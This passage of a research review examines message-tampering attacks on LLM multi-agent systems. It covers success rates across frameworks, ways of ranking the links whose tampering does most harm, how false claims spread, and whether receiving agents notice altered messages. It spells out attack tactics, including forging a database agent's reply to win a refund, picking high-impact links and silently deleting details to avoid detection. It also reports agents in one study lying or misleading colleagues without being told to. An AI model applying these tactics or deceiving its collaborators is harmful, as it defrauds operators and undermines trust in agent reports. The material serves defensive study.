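Later papers have also run the attack, usually as a baseline for their own attack or defence. Two papers from 2025 reported high success rates with open models from Meta's Llama 3.1 family. *To trust or not to trust*, which has the same lead author as the original paper, tested the refusal goal on Camel with a small model of 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, the systems refused 73.5% to 94.6% of tasks across three structures and four sets of problems.

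*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* used the 70-billion-parameter model and averaged its results over the three levels of persuasion. The attacker got the specified behaviour on 47.6% to 81.8% of tasks and a refusal on 62.2% to 84.6%. For the specified behaviour, the chain was the most vulnerable structure on five of the six sets of tasks. The original success was therefore probably not specific to GPT-4o.

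The most informative repeat is the reconstruction that Lun and colleagues published in October 2026. They ran it on Gemma 4 31B, an open model that Google released that year. They tested the two specified behaviours, the shifted letter and the extra function, but not refusals. The next table compares the two studies' average success rates across the four structures, with no defence in place. The 2025 multiple-choice figures combine biology and physics.

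| Framework and task | He and colleagues, 2025 | Lun and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, multiple choice | 57% | 60% |
| AutoGen, HumanEval | 91% | 100% |
| AutoGen, MBPP | 89% | 100% |
| Camel, multiple choice | 64% | 30% |
| Camel, HumanEval | 91% | 37% |
| Camel, MBPP | 90% | 27% |

The rebuilt attack worked on every programming problem in every structure on AutoGen, but it usually failed on Camel, even though the original attack had always worked there.

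The 2025 and 2026 averages for AutoGen's multiple-choice questions are nearly identical, but the results also disagree on which communication structure is most vulnerable. In 2025 the chain was the most vulnerable, at around 90%, and the mesh was at roughly half that. In 2026 the chain was the least vulnerable, at 20.1%, and the mesh the most, at 83.7%. On Camel, the chain was again the most vulnerable in 2026 for all three sets of tasks, though the multiple-choice rates ranged from 89.8% in the chain to 1.4% in the tree. Lun and colleagues conclude that one can't infer how robust a system is from its communication structure. Their results show at least that the 2025 ranking of structures doesn't always hold.

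The two studies agree most closely on MetaGPT, where both teams took over most of the output using different models and separately written attackers. Lun and colleagues, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, succeeded on 90% of HumanEval problems and 100% of MBPP problems.

### Why the two studies disagree

Newer models' resistance to strange instructions can't fully explain the attack's low success rates on Camel, because the attack succeeded every time against the same Gemma model on AutoGen's programming problems. Any effect of the model must depend on how the framework presents messages to it.

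The attackers also differed. Lun and colleagues' attacker ran on a different model, and the 2025 experiments had already shown that the attacker's model affects the result. It also copied the format of each intercepted message because, as they point out, cruder versions of the attack often fail when the altered text crashes the program reading it. Camel's messages follow a set pattern, so some attacks on it could have failed because the altered messages were badly formed, not because the system detected them. A more careful attacker would get through in those cases.

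The studies also define success differently. In 2025, He and colleagues looked for the attacker's specified behaviour in the output. In 2026, Lun and colleagues counted tasks on which manipulation made the final output incorrect. Suppose an attacker wants the agents to answer F but confuses them into choosing C, when the right answer is B. The attack fails by the 2025 definition but could succeed by the 2026 one. A program that solves its problem and also lists the user's files is a clear success by the 2025 definition, but whether it counts as incorrect depends on the scoring.

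Lun and colleagues also used a different question set, with 707 questions from across science, technology, engineering and mathematics, not only biology and physics. They set their models to always choose the most likely next token, which removes random variation but means that each rate comes from one fixed run.

Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Lun and colleagues treat their success rates without a defence as only indicative. This hardly mattered for their purposes, because they needed an attack that worked often enough to show whether their defence stopped it.

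A third set of results supports the view that the test conditions matter at least as much as the model. In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) based their attack on the one from 2025 and tried it on groups of eight agents answering multiple-choice questions. Without a defence, it succeeded only 14% of the time on average: 20.9% in a chain, 13.4% in a tree and 7.2% in a hub. The low rate is unlikely to be due to a more resistant model, because the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker relative of the model that had readily followed the attacker's instructions in 2025.

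The scoring is a likelier explanation. Shi and colleagues counted the group as correct if at least half of its agents gave the right answer, so an attack that completely convinced three of eight agents still counted as a failure. In a 2025 chain, the attacker would have needed to convince only the second agent, as long as the third went along with it.

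## How much damage does one tampered link do?

Li and colleagues measured the harm from a single tampered link. They ran each task without tampering, then ran it again while a language model replaced the messages on one link with relevant but false information. Every agent, including the receiver, ran normally and could ignore the false information, correct it or pass it on. They repeated this for every link, keeping the attacker's goal for each task the same so that only the tampered link changed.

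This attack is closer to the refund fraud than to the 2025 attacks that shifted letters and added functions. In the researchers' example, rewriting a database agent's message turns a correct refusal into an approval.

They tested eight communication structures, including a chain with 4 links, a ring with 5, a hub with 8 and a mesh with 20. Two of the eight were random networks of seven agents. The agents worked on three kinds of task:

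- Customer service: 20 invented cases about refunds, exchanges and warranties. Five agents have different roles, and each sees only the records its role requires.
- Software engineering: 50 programming problems from HumanEval. The agents have different roles, but all of them see the full problem.
- Debate: 75 mathematics and common-sense questions. The agents are identical and all see the question.

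The agents ran on five models that anyone can download, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The largest had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models. In each run, the attacker used the same model as the agents.

Their success rate is the share of originally correct tasks that became wrong.

The customer service rates of about 35% for a chain and 10% for a mesh are averages over the links and models. In debate, the average was at most about 7%.

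### One hundred refund cases

Without an attack, the chain decided 89% of customer service cases correctly and the mesh 83%, averaged over the five models. Applied to 100 refund cases, the results look roughly like this:

| | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without tampering | 89 | 83 |
| Correct decisions overturned by tampering with an average link | 31 | 8 |
| Correct decisions that survive | 58 | 75 |

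The mesh did the job slightly worse than the chain without interference, but much better when someone interfered. The 31 overturned decisions in the chain include any wrong decision, so not all of them would pay a thief. Some could deny refunds to honest customers.

The damage from tampering also varies widely between links. In customer service, the most damaging fifth of links accounted for 59% of successful attacks. Suppose a system has ten links and decides all 100 cases correctly without tampering. If tampering with an average link overturns 20 decisions, attacking each link in turn produces 200 successes. The worst two links would account for 118 of these, an average of 59 each, and the other eight for about 10 each.

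The 59% figure probably overstates the concentration somewhat. Li and colleagues picked the worst links after seeing the results, and with only 20 cases per link for each model and structure, some links will have looked bad by chance. They also tried to predict the worst links in advance, which avoids this problem, and still found a clear imbalance.

### Why divided information is riskier

The researchers attribute the difference between tasks to what each agent knows. In customer service, the supervisor may depend on a single agent for the delivery date. If that agent's message is false, nothing else in the supervisor's input contradicts it. In the other two tasks, an agent that receives a false message still has the original problem or question and can work out the answer again.

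This comparison can't prove the explanation, because the tasks differ in other ways. A better test would keep the task the same and add a second source for the same information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did almost exactly this in *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of communication faults. They introduced the faults themselves and didn't model an attacker, but one type of fault changed a message's content while leaving it readable, as an interceptor does.

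In the researchers' basic system, a worker agent gathers evidence and sends it to a verifier, which passes it to the agent that makes the decision. In another version, the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent. When the researchers corrupted the evidence on its way to the verifier, the version with the extra link had a success rate 42 percentage points higher. When they corrupted the information before it reached the worker, the extra link made almost no difference, because both paths carried the same false information.

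A second path helps if it carries the original information rather than another copy of the false message. In the refund case, a link from the shipping company's records to the supervisor could expose a false delivery date, but a third agent repeating the database agent's altered message could not.

A correct result can hide the fact that an agent believed the false message. In a smaller test of the version with the extra link, every run succeeded despite the faults, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The other path kept the result correct even though no agent rejected the false message.

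*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared an error that reaches one agent with an error that reaches all of them. The experiment tested three Qwen models and six ways of organising the agents on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. A factual error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same error in the agents' shared input lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

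The shared error also misled more agents, so the loss of an honest source explains only part of the difference. In practice the two go together, since an error that reaches every agent leaves none to correct it. With one model, the mesh's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when the error was in the shared input, so its connections helped little once the agents had started from the same false information.

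### Predicting which links matter

Li and colleagues wanted to find the dangerous links before any attack, so that a system's owner could protect those first. Their method, MESA, gives each link e a score, which is the average of eight ranks:

score(e) = (r₁(e) + r₂(e) + … + r₈(e)) / 8

Each rank runs from 0 for the least risky link in the system to 1 for the riskiest. Tied links share their average rank. Six of the ranks come from the link's position in the network:

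- the share of shortest routes between agents that use the link
- how long a detour a message would need without the link: 1 if there is no other route, otherwise 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of links in the shortest detour
- whether there is any other route at all (1 if not, 0 if so)
- how many connections the better-connected of the two agents has
- how many links lead out of the sending agent
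- how many links lead into the receiving agent

The last three measures count in reverse, so a link that ranks highest on one of them gets 0 instead of 1. They are reversed because an agent with more connections has more chances to compare messages.

The other two ranks come from running the system without an attack. The researchers measure how much accuracy falls when they remove the link, and again when they keep the link but replace its messages with filler that contains no information. If blanking each of three links in turn lowers accuracy by 30, 10 and 0 percentage points, the links get ranks of 1, 0.5 and 0 on that measure.

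To test the score, the researchers calculated it on one half of the tasks and attacked the system on the other half, then swapped the halves. They used customer service cases, three models and five structures, leaving out the mesh. The table shows the share of successful attacks that entered through the selected links.

| How the links were chosen | Top 10% of links | Top 20% of links |
|---|---|---|
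| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| By network position only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| By the full score | 33.9% | 42.9% |

Choosing 10% of links at random covers more than 10% of attacks, probably because the researchers round up to a whole link, and one link is a quarter of a four-link chain. Ranking links by the attack results themselves would have covered 39.6% of attacks with 10% of links, so the full score came fairly close to the best possible choice.

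A link's position in the network, used alone, predicted the damage from tampering barely better than chance. Most of the improvement in prediction came from removing or blanking links and observing the effect, which tests whether the agents depend on a message. An owner who looks only at a diagram of the system is therefore likely to protect the wrong links.

The researchers also tried to measure redundancy directly, by checking whether the content of a message appeared elsewhere in the receiving agent's input. They dropped this measure because it mostly reflected how many other messages the agent had. The redundancy explanation therefore rests on comparisons between tasks and systems, not on a direct measurement for each link.

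As predicted, the score did poorly on programming problems, where every agent sees the full specification, and on the two random networks, which offer many alternative routes. On the programming problems, it beat random selection by only 1.2 percentage points. When the researchers rebuilt the customer service system in different software, LangGraph, high-scoring links again tended to be the most damaging. They left the mesh out of this comparison because almost no attacks on it succeeded.

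### Harm and reachability

A link can be dangerous to tamper with and still be hard to reach. Li and colleagues sorted the customer service links by what an attacker would need to influence the messages on them:

- Messages from the customer-facing agent: ordinary access as a customer
- Messages from the database agent: the ability to write to records that users can edit
- Messages from the policy agent: the ability to change the company's own reference documents
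- Messages from the supervisor, manager or transaction agent: interception, or control of an internal agent

Tampering with the last group did the most harm, succeeding about 70% of the time in a ring. The success rate was 5% to 18% on links from the customer-facing and database agents. Of these two, the database agent's tampered messages did more damage because other agents treated its reports as facts but were more sceptical of what came from a customer.

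The refund fraud alters a message from a database agent, so a customer could reach that link too, through the order's delivery notes.

These groups make sense for an outside attacker, but less so for someone who already controls an intermediary. The operator of a broker that carries every message between the agents can alter the supervisor's messages as easily as the database agent's, so the links where tampering does the most harm are no harder to attack than the others.

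Another test limited the attacker to reachable links, with one chosen at random for each task. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 16.3% of the time in a hub and 4% to 5% of the time in a chain, ring or mesh. The large gap between the chain and the mesh almost disappeared. That gap seems to come mainly from internal links, so it matters a lot for interception and very little for a dishonest customer.

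### Two, three and five links

An attacker in control of an intermediary may not stop at one link. Li and colleagues let the attacker alter two, three or five links at once, chosen from the top of the ranking, from the bottom or at random. These are the success rates in customer service across all eight structures and five models:

| Links altered | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
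| 2 | 48% | 35% | about 26% |
| 3 | 46% | 39% | about 28% |
| 5 | 47% | 50% | 42% |

Tampering with two well-chosen links did about as much damage as tampering with five. Which links were tampered with mattered less as the number grew, partly because the ring has only five links and the chain has fewer.

The ranking is also useful to an attacker, so the researchers advise owners to treat it as sensitive. Keeping it secret would offer only limited protection, though, because an attacker who knows the agents' roles could guess that the link into the deciding agent is a good target.

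### More false messages, or worse ones?

An attacker also has to decide how often to alter messages and how much to change in each. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this. In one of its two methods, a language model inserted errors into one agent's messages, and the researchers could set the share of messages altered and the share of lines changed in each.

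The next table shows how many HumanEval programming problems six multi-agent systems solved on average, using GPT-3.5. Without any errors, they solved 65%.

| Share of the agent's messages altered | 20% of lines wrong | 40% of lines wrong | 60% of lines wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| 40% | 53% | not tested | not tested |
| 60% | 48% | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | 39% | 30% | 23% |

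The 39% figure is the average of the six systems' individual results. One table in the paper gives 48.44% for this setting, but that appears to be a misprint because another table has the lower figure.

Tripling the number of altered messages in the mildest attack reduced accuracy to 48%, while tripling the number of errors in each message reduced it only to 54%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the number of false messages matters more than the number of errors in each. They suggest that a message full of errors prompts the other agents to ask for a correction. Three of the six systems did slightly better when the share of wrong lines rose from 40% to 60%.

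This protection disappeared when the attacker altered every message. Accuracy then kept falling, from 39% to 23%, as the attacker added more errors to each message. Asking for a correction doesn't help an agent if the correction arrives over the same tampered link.

The kind of error also mattered. When every message was altered, the systems solved 48% of problems if the changes introduced syntax errors, but only 39% if the code was valid and did the wrong thing. In one example, the agents noticed a bug but accepted the same code once it included a comment saying the bug had been fixed.

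Leaving out part of a message can be even less noticeable than changing it. Zhou and colleagues found no immediate sign of trouble in 76% of failed runs where part of a message was missing, compared with 26% where the content was wrong. When the final evidence message never arrived, every failure with complete records showed an immediate sign. An interceptor who wants to stay hidden might therefore do better to delete one detail than to block the whole message.

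### Does the communication structure matter?

Huang and colleagues recommended hierarchies, in which one agent oversees others. Averaged over four kinds of task, two models and both of their methods, errors lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. One method rewrote an agent's instructions, which makes it an attack through a compromised agent. The other, which altered messages, lowered accuracy by about 4, 11 and 20 points on average, so the order was the same.

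The systems under these labels also differed in ways that may matter more than their structure. One of the two hierarchical systems was a debate in which a judge saw answers from two agents, and the researchers credit the judge's access to several versions of the answer. One of the two flat systems, Camel, had only two agents, so if one sends a false message, the other has no third agent's message to compare it with. Redundancy therefore explains the result at least as well as hierarchy does.

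Later studies rank the structures differently. The mesh was the safest structure in Li and colleagues' customer service tests. But it was the most vulnerable on AutoGen's multiple-choice questions in Lun and colleagues' reconstruction. In the 2025 experiments, it lost its advantage when the attacker targeted the last speaker.

Some of the disagreement may come from whether the other agents have any way to know that a claim is false. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim, an outdated notice about moving a data source, in the first agent's instructions. In five of six frameworks, every agent repeated the claim or relied on it. In the two mesh frameworks, this took no more than about three steps.

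They model this spread much as one would model an infection. If n of the agents that write to you already accept a false claim, and each has a probability β of persuading you in a given round, the probability that you newly accept it is:

P = 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

For the mesh, the best fit to the data was β = 0.37, which means that one persuaded colleague convinces an agent 37% of the time and four convince it 84% of the time. In this model, more links from persuaded agents can only spread the claim faster. Honest messages have no separate effect, and the fitted rate at which agents abandon the claim was close to zero.

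The opposite happened in customer service, where more links meant more protection. The difference makes sense given what the agents knew. In debate or programming, agents can check a false answer against the question. An agent that reads a plausible notice about a data source has no reason to doubt it. More links do harm when they repeat the same falsehood, because hearing it from four other agents makes it more convincing. They help when they bring independent information.

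The damage also depends on which agent the falsehood enters through. When Xie and colleagues planted a claim in the central agent of a hub, it spread to the whole system every time in both frameworks they tested. When they planted it in an outer agent, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted a false claim, presented as company policy, into two frameworks that both used a hub, LangGraph and CrewAI. The claim ended up in the final output of every task in LangGraph, but only 32% to 52% of tasks in CrewAI, depending on the type of task. The difference must come from something other than the use of a hub, such as how the software passes messages on or the agents' instructions.

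How the designer divides the work can matter just as much. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful requests from a malicious user, not interception. In two hub arrangements of GPT-4o agents, the harmful request succeeded on 3% of browser tasks when one agent carried out single steps under close supervision, and on 38% when the hub divided the work between two specialists. A specialist that sees only a small piece of a task may not recognise the harm, just as a supervisor shown only a reported date may miss the fraud.

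The evidence therefore doesn't support a general ranking of structures. Chains did badly in several studies, and there is good reason to worry about any system where a decision depends on one agent's unverified report. But a chain whose last agent can look up the original records may be safer than a mesh whose agents all rely on the same false message. An owner would have to test the actual system to find out, for instance by blanking the messages on each link in turn.

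### One attack, several success rates

Comparing structures across papers is harder still because the papers measure different things. Suppose the shop handles 100 refund cases and decides 80 correctly when nobody interferes. When an attacker tampers with a link, 24 of those 80 decisions become wrong and 4 of the other 20 become right, perhaps because the altered message makes an agent check the records again. The shop approves a refund as the attacker wanted in 18 cases, and the false delivery date appears in the final report in 50.

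| What the researchers count | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions that become wrong | Li and colleagues | 24 of 80, or 30% |
| Fall in accuracy | Huang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues | from 80% to 60%, or 20 points |
| Outputs with the attacker's chosen behaviour | He and colleagues | 18% |
| Outputs that contain the false claim | Xie and colleagues (*From Spark to Fire*) | 50% |

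All four results describe the same attack on the same system. The fall in accuracy is smaller than the number of overturned decisions because the four accidental corrections offset some of the damage. Huang and colleagues likewise found several cases in which inserted errors improved a system's results, because agents fixed an old error while going back to fix the new one.

For some tasks, Zhou and colleagues required the right evidence as well as the right answer. In one of their examples, the system gave the expected answer but failed because three pieces of evidence had been lost on the way. The rule is sensible for a system whose decisions somebody may have to audit, but it produces a higher failure rate than a test that checks only answers.

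Lun and colleagues may also have counted a working program as a failure if it contained the attacker's extra function. Otherwise, the attack's 100% success rate on AutoGen's programming problems would mean that AutoGen had solved every problem when it wasn't under attack, which is unlikely.

An attack's success rate can sometimes be converted to a fall in accuracy if the paper also reports the system's accuracy without an attack. The customer service chain got 89% of cases right when untouched, so the 35% success rate corresponds to a fall of at most about 31 percentage points. Altered messages lowered the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' linear systems by about 20 points. The two results are therefore closer than 35% and 20% suggest, although the tasks, the models and the number of altered messages still differ.

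## Do receiving agents notice that a message does not fit its sender?

A tampered link does little harm if the receiving agent doubts what arrives over it. The agent has no copy of the original message, but an altered one may still clash with other things it knows. In the refund fraud, an attacker changes the database agent's reply so that an expired order appears to qualify. The supervisor could notice four kinds of mismatch:

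- **Conflict with facts:** the customer's own request mentions that the headphones came six weeks ago.
- **Contradiction of an earlier statement:** the database agent has already told the supervisor that the parcel arrived 41 days ago.
- **Change of style:** the database agent normally replies with an order number and a date, but this reply is three chatty sentences.
- **Request outside the sender's role:** the reply tells the supervisor to skip the usual approval, although the database agent's only job is to look things up.

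The supervisor can check a message against facts and earlier statements only if they are still in its input. Whether the style or role seems wrong depends on what the attacker writes. The refund attacker changes only a verdict and a date, so the altered reply makes no unusual request and may read just like a genuine one.

### Facts that the receiving agent already has

Agents seem to catch false messages best when they can check them against information they already have. Li and colleagues found that debating agents often correct misleading messages because they can all see the question, which helps explain why tampering rarely changed the outcome of their debates. But a correct outcome doesn't prove that anyone noticed the tampering. When Zhou and colleagues tested a setup with a second path for the evidence, an agent accepted the false version in nearly every successful run.

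Agents also seem to trust some roles more than others. False messages from the database agent, whose reports the others treated as facts, did more damage than those from the customer-facing agent, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to this uneven trust. If they are right, the refund attacker has chosen a good link to attack, because the supervisor is least likely to question the agent whose message the attacker changed.

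The researchers inferred this from attack success rates, though, and did not test belief directly. The database agent also supplies the delivery date, which decides many refund cases, so its messages could do more damage even if the supervisor trusted both agents equally. Sending the same false statement under each agent's name would show whether the supervisor trusts one more than the other.

*AgentsNet* (2025), a benchmark in which networked agents solve problems by messaging their neighbours, contains a run in which one agent wrongly described the layout of the network. Only one other agent pointed out that this contradicted two other agents' reports. In another run, two agents each told the other that it planned to pair with someone else. Both plans fell through, but neither agent asked again. These are single transcripts, so they show that agents can catch or miss a mismatch, but not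 how often.

### Contradictions of earlier statements

To notice that a message contradicts an earlier one from the same sender, an agent needs to remember the earlier one. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) tested an agent that arranged 2 to 20 meetings at once. The agent did almost as well with the full history of proposals and replies as with perfect retrieval of the relevant messages. When it discarded messages by age, it could lose an earlier rejection while keeping the rest of the conversation, and then propose a time that someone had already turned down. A supervisor with the same memory rule could lose the database agent's first, true statement. Keeping the full history means the model has to read more text each time.

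The best figures on how often agents doubt each other come from a simulated workplace. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had five agents represent the employees of a company, four of whom had to divide up tasks. Two employees, Alice and Carol, privately refused to work with a third, Bob, because he had harassed them. Their agents learned this from private messages and were told to keep it confidential, but the agent chairing the discussion kept asking for concrete reasons.

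In 70 runs with the strictest confidentiality instruction, 28% of Alice's and Carol's agents made false claims, though nobody had told them to lie, and another 41% misled their colleagues using true statements.

To find out how often agents became suspicious, the researchers had a language model read each agent's reasoning, private notes and public posts in 82 runs with that instruction. It found 213 points at which an agent questioned whether a colleague was truthful. Agents dismissed 26 of these doubts and kept 187, of which about half were firm conclusions and half were suspicions. At least one lasting doubt arose in 60 of the 82 runs.

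| What the agent doubted | Number of doubts |
|---|---|
| An account of what someone had said or agreed earlier | 95 |
| A claim about the sender's own situation | 46 |
| A stated reason that seemed to be a pretext | 27 |
| Another claim of fact | 14 |
| A selective account | 5 |

About half the doubts concerned the record of the conversation. In one run, Carol's agent told Alice's agent that its new reason contradicted an answer it had already given twice. This kind of check could expose an altered message. But the category also covers agents that misreported what someone else had said or presented a division of tasks as agreed when it wasn't, so the number of self-contradictions caught is unknown.

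Agents made 62% of their doubts public, raised 18% only with the employee they worked for, and gave no visible sign of the other 20%. In one run, Bob's agent privately concluded that Carol's agent was refusing to cooperate, but only asked the chair for a decision. A supervisor that doubted the delivery date but still approved the refund would not stop the fraud.

These figures don't give a detection rate. The model that counted the doubts recorded what agents believed but had no information about which statements were deceptive, so its counts don't show how many lies went unquestioned or how many doubts were mistaken. Taraz and colleagues report that 50 of the doubts concerned Bob's agent or the chair, neither of which had a secret to protect, so some of these may have been false alarms.

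The chair's agent had the most doubts, 62 of the 187. Its instructions to press for reasons may have made it more suspicious, though it also had more chances to examine what others said. The number of doubts also varied by model, from 12 in ten runs with GLM-5.2 to 40 in ten runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### Requests outside the sender's role

The agents that He et al. (2025) attacked often failed to object when another agent exceeded its role, as with the invented rule for encoding answers. They generally did not treat a claim of authority as a warning sign.

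Newer models can be harder to sway by another agent's example. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave agents impossible software repairs and a standing restriction against editing protected material. OpenAI's Sol never made a forbidden edit after learning that another agent had done so, whether or not that agent had been punished. In its reasoning, Sol generally treated the other agent's behaviour as irrelevant to the repair. A different model often suspected a trap or a prompt injection when the other agent had gone unpunished.

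When Sol received a forged authorisation, its reasoning identified a conflict between the claimed permission and the standing restriction, instead of treating the information as irrelevant. In the refund workflow, a message saying that another agent had skipped the approval might therefore have less effect than one saying that a manager had waived it.

Neither result says much about the refund fraud itself, because reporting a delivery date is exactly what the database agent is supposed to do.

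### Changes of style

None of these studies measures how often a receiving agent notices that another agent's style has changed. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* uses a separate checker to test whether each message is consistent with its sender's characteristics, but this doesn't show whether the receiving agent would notice a mismatch on its own.

Ye and colleagues showed that a text's style can influence models more than the tag that identifies its source. The models misjudged what kind of text they were reading, but they didn't become suspicious. An agent could likewise respond to a strange style without questioning who wrote the message.

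Style may also be a weak clue when agents share a model. Li and colleagues used the same model for the agents and the attacker that rewrote their messages, so the altered text probably resembled the genuine text. An honest agent's style can also change, for example when its owner updates the model or its instructions.

### Warning agents about an imposter

One possible remedy is to warn agents that a colleague may be deceiving them. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) tested this in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* with four agents that played chess as a team. All four normally ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they played against a chess program set to the strength of a national-level player.

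On each turn, a chess engine offered the team four moves of different quality without revealing which was best. The agents then went through three steps:

1. Each agent analysed one of the moves and graded it.
2. Each agent read all four analyses and recommended a move.
3. The agents voted.

In some games, one agent on each turn was an imposter that misrepresented its assigned move and argued for a weak one. The researchers played 20 games in each condition and had the engine evaluate the final positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means that the team is ahead by the equivalent of one pawn. These are the median scores:

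| | No warning | Every agent warned |
|---|---|---|
| No imposter | +198 | +46.5 |
| Weaker imposter | −116 | +72 |
| Stronger imposter | −284.5 | +145 |

The warning was only that an imposter might be present, but agents tended to behave as if one certainly was. In a game without an imposter, one agent accused a colleague because its analysis included an impossible pawn capture, which was an honest mistake. Another agent found errors in its own analysis and concluded that it must have been the imposter. When the researchers replaced one player with a weaker but honest model, the others accused the weaker model.

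So the agents could notice that a message conflicted with the facts and still be wrong about why. That error matters less when a message has been altered than when an imposter sent it. As long as the supervisor checks the delivery date before paying, it doesn't need to know whether the database agent lied, made a mistake or had its message changed by an interceptor.

### How often the model identified the imposter

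A separate copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the agents ran on, read complete discussions and tried to identify the imposters. It caught 52 of 132, or 39%, and wrongly accused 22 honest agents.

In a later test, the same model judged each agent from different material, namely the four opening analyses and that agent's second message. It caught 87% of 240 imposters and wrongly flagged 11% of 720 honest agents. The 39% figure is therefore not a fixed limit on the model's ability, although the researchers rely on it to argue that the agents' own model can't judge deception. Even at the better rates, over 100 turns with one imposter and three honest agents each, the model would catch 87 imposters and wrongly accuse about 33 honest agents.

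Both tests used an outside judge, so neither measured how often the players identified the imposter. In 69% of the 4,644 turns with an imposter, none of the three honest agents voted for its move, and in 25% all three did. These votes are only indirect evidence, because agents who rejected the move may have preferred another one without suspecting anybody.

In the first test, most of the judge's false accusations came from treating a change of mind as a sign of guilt. But the discussion was meant to change minds, and in games with no imposter or warning, it altered the agents' initial preference on 72 of 314 turns. Of those changes, 46 led to a better move. Contradicting an earlier statement is therefore weak evidence of deceit among agents that are supposed to learn from each other. It should be stronger evidence with the database agent, since a recorded delivery date is unlikely to change.

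### Why the researchers advise against self-policing

Le Mercier and colleagues advise against asking agents to police each other. Warnings led to poor results when no imposter was present, and warned agents produced 57% more reasoning text per turn. An imposter in the discussion can also read every accusation and learn what gave it away.

Agents also sometimes misinterpreted outside information about their teammates. In another condition, they saw a detector's estimate of the probability that each teammate was an imposter. When there was no imposter, nearly all the estimates were correctly zero. Some agents took this as reassurance, as intended, but others took it as proof that their teammates were good at chess. Among agents that had recommended the best move against the majority, 22 of 26 gave it up after seeing the estimates, compared with 8 of 26 without them.

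The researchers would rather have a separate detector remove a suspected agent without telling the others. The next section discusses separate checkers.

When an imposter was present, warned teams finished in much better positions than unwarned teams. By the study's averages rather than its medians, a warning worsened a team's position by about 112 centipawns without an imposter and improved it by about 250 to 305 with one. On those figures, warnings would help overall only if imposters appeared in roughly three or more games out of ten. A permanent warning would probably do more harm than good for a company whose messages are rarely altered by an attacker.

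Even this estimate is rough. The warning only reduced how often the team fell for the stronger imposter's bad moves from 19.7% to 17.5%, so much of the improvement must have come from something else. The imposter's instructions also differed somewhat between the warned and unwarned games. Without an imposter, warned agents chose the best move almost as often as unwarned ones (67% versus 69%). The significance test combines the final position with the amount of reasoning and other measures, so it doesn't rule out chance as the explanation for the fall from +198 to +46.5.

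### False senders and honest ones

In both the chess games and *Trilemma*, the sender was deceptive, so neither study tests tampering in transit. A deceptive agent writes all its own messages and can try to keep them consistent, whereas an interceptor alters a message from an honest agent, whose earlier messages may contradict the altered one. A receiving agent that kept a good record of earlier messages might therefore notice tampering more easily than a colleague's lie.

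The chess agents had little opportunity to compare a message with its sender's past behaviour. They could compare a colleague's first and second messages about the same move, but they couldn't see earlier turns. In most conditions, the researchers also chose a new imposter each turn.

### Models reading altered versions of their own words

More direct tests of whether models notice an altered history change the model's own messages. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changes a model's answer and tests whether the model reacts without being told to look for tampering. It also describes two earlier studies that altered models' written reasoning and then asked the models whether anyone had changed it. Both found modest detection rates. The paper warns that models tend to answer yes to such questions, which can make them seem better at detecting changes than they are.

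*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the model after the conversation has ended. The model picks one of two fixed answers, either that it wrote all its earlier turns or that someone inserted some of the text, and can't explain its choice. This avoids a plain yes-or-no question but still tells the model that tampering is possible, which a supervisor agent handling an ordinary refund would not be told.

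A model may also detect changes to its own text more easily than changes to another agent's, because it can compare its own text with what it intended to write. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that a model stores information about the topic it intends to write about. The researchers had a model answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. By changing the stored information, they could make the model report an insertion that never happened or miss a real one it had previously caught. The model's report therefore depended partly on whether the text matched its stored intention.

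The supervisor has no stored intention for a message that the database agent wrote, so it can only compare the message with other text in its input. Good results on self-recognition would therefore not show that a model can recognise tampering with another agent's message.

### Asking the sender to confirm

The database agent is better placed than the supervisor to recognise the change, so the supervisor could quote the delivery date back to it and ask whether it is right. None of these studies measures how often agents do this with an honest sender, or how often it exposes tampering. In *Trilemma*, agents repeatedly asked colleagues for their reasons, but a deceptive colleague could answer with another misleading statement.

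In the refund example, the attacker controls only the link from the database agent, so the question would reach that agent unaltered. The database agent is honest and could see that the quoted date is wrong, but its correction would have to come back over the link the attacker controls.

Asking the sender to confirm a message works only if the answer travels by a different route from the intercepted message. In a shared channel like the one in *Trilemma*, the database agent could warn every other agent at once, unless the attacker also controlled what the channel displayed.

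### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates the effect of inconsistency with a sender's earlier behaviour. A suitable test would give the supervisor the same false message each time and change only what came before it. Suppose the false reply always says that the parcel arrived 12 days ago and the order qualifies:

| Version | What the supervisor has already read |
|---|---|
| No earlier statement | The database agent confirmed the order number and price |
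| Break from the sender's record | The database agent said that the parcel arrived 41 days ago |
| Same fact from another sender | A shipping agent said that the parcel arrived 41 days ago |

Comparing only the first two versions would not show whether the supervisor objects because the sender contradicted itself or because the date is wrong, since a supervisor that has read the earlier statement also knows the true date. The version in which the shipping agent states the date separates these two reasons. If the supervisor objects more often when the database agent contradicts itself than when it contradicts the shipping agent, it is taking into account who made the earlier statement. Equal rates would mean that it is only comparing the dates.

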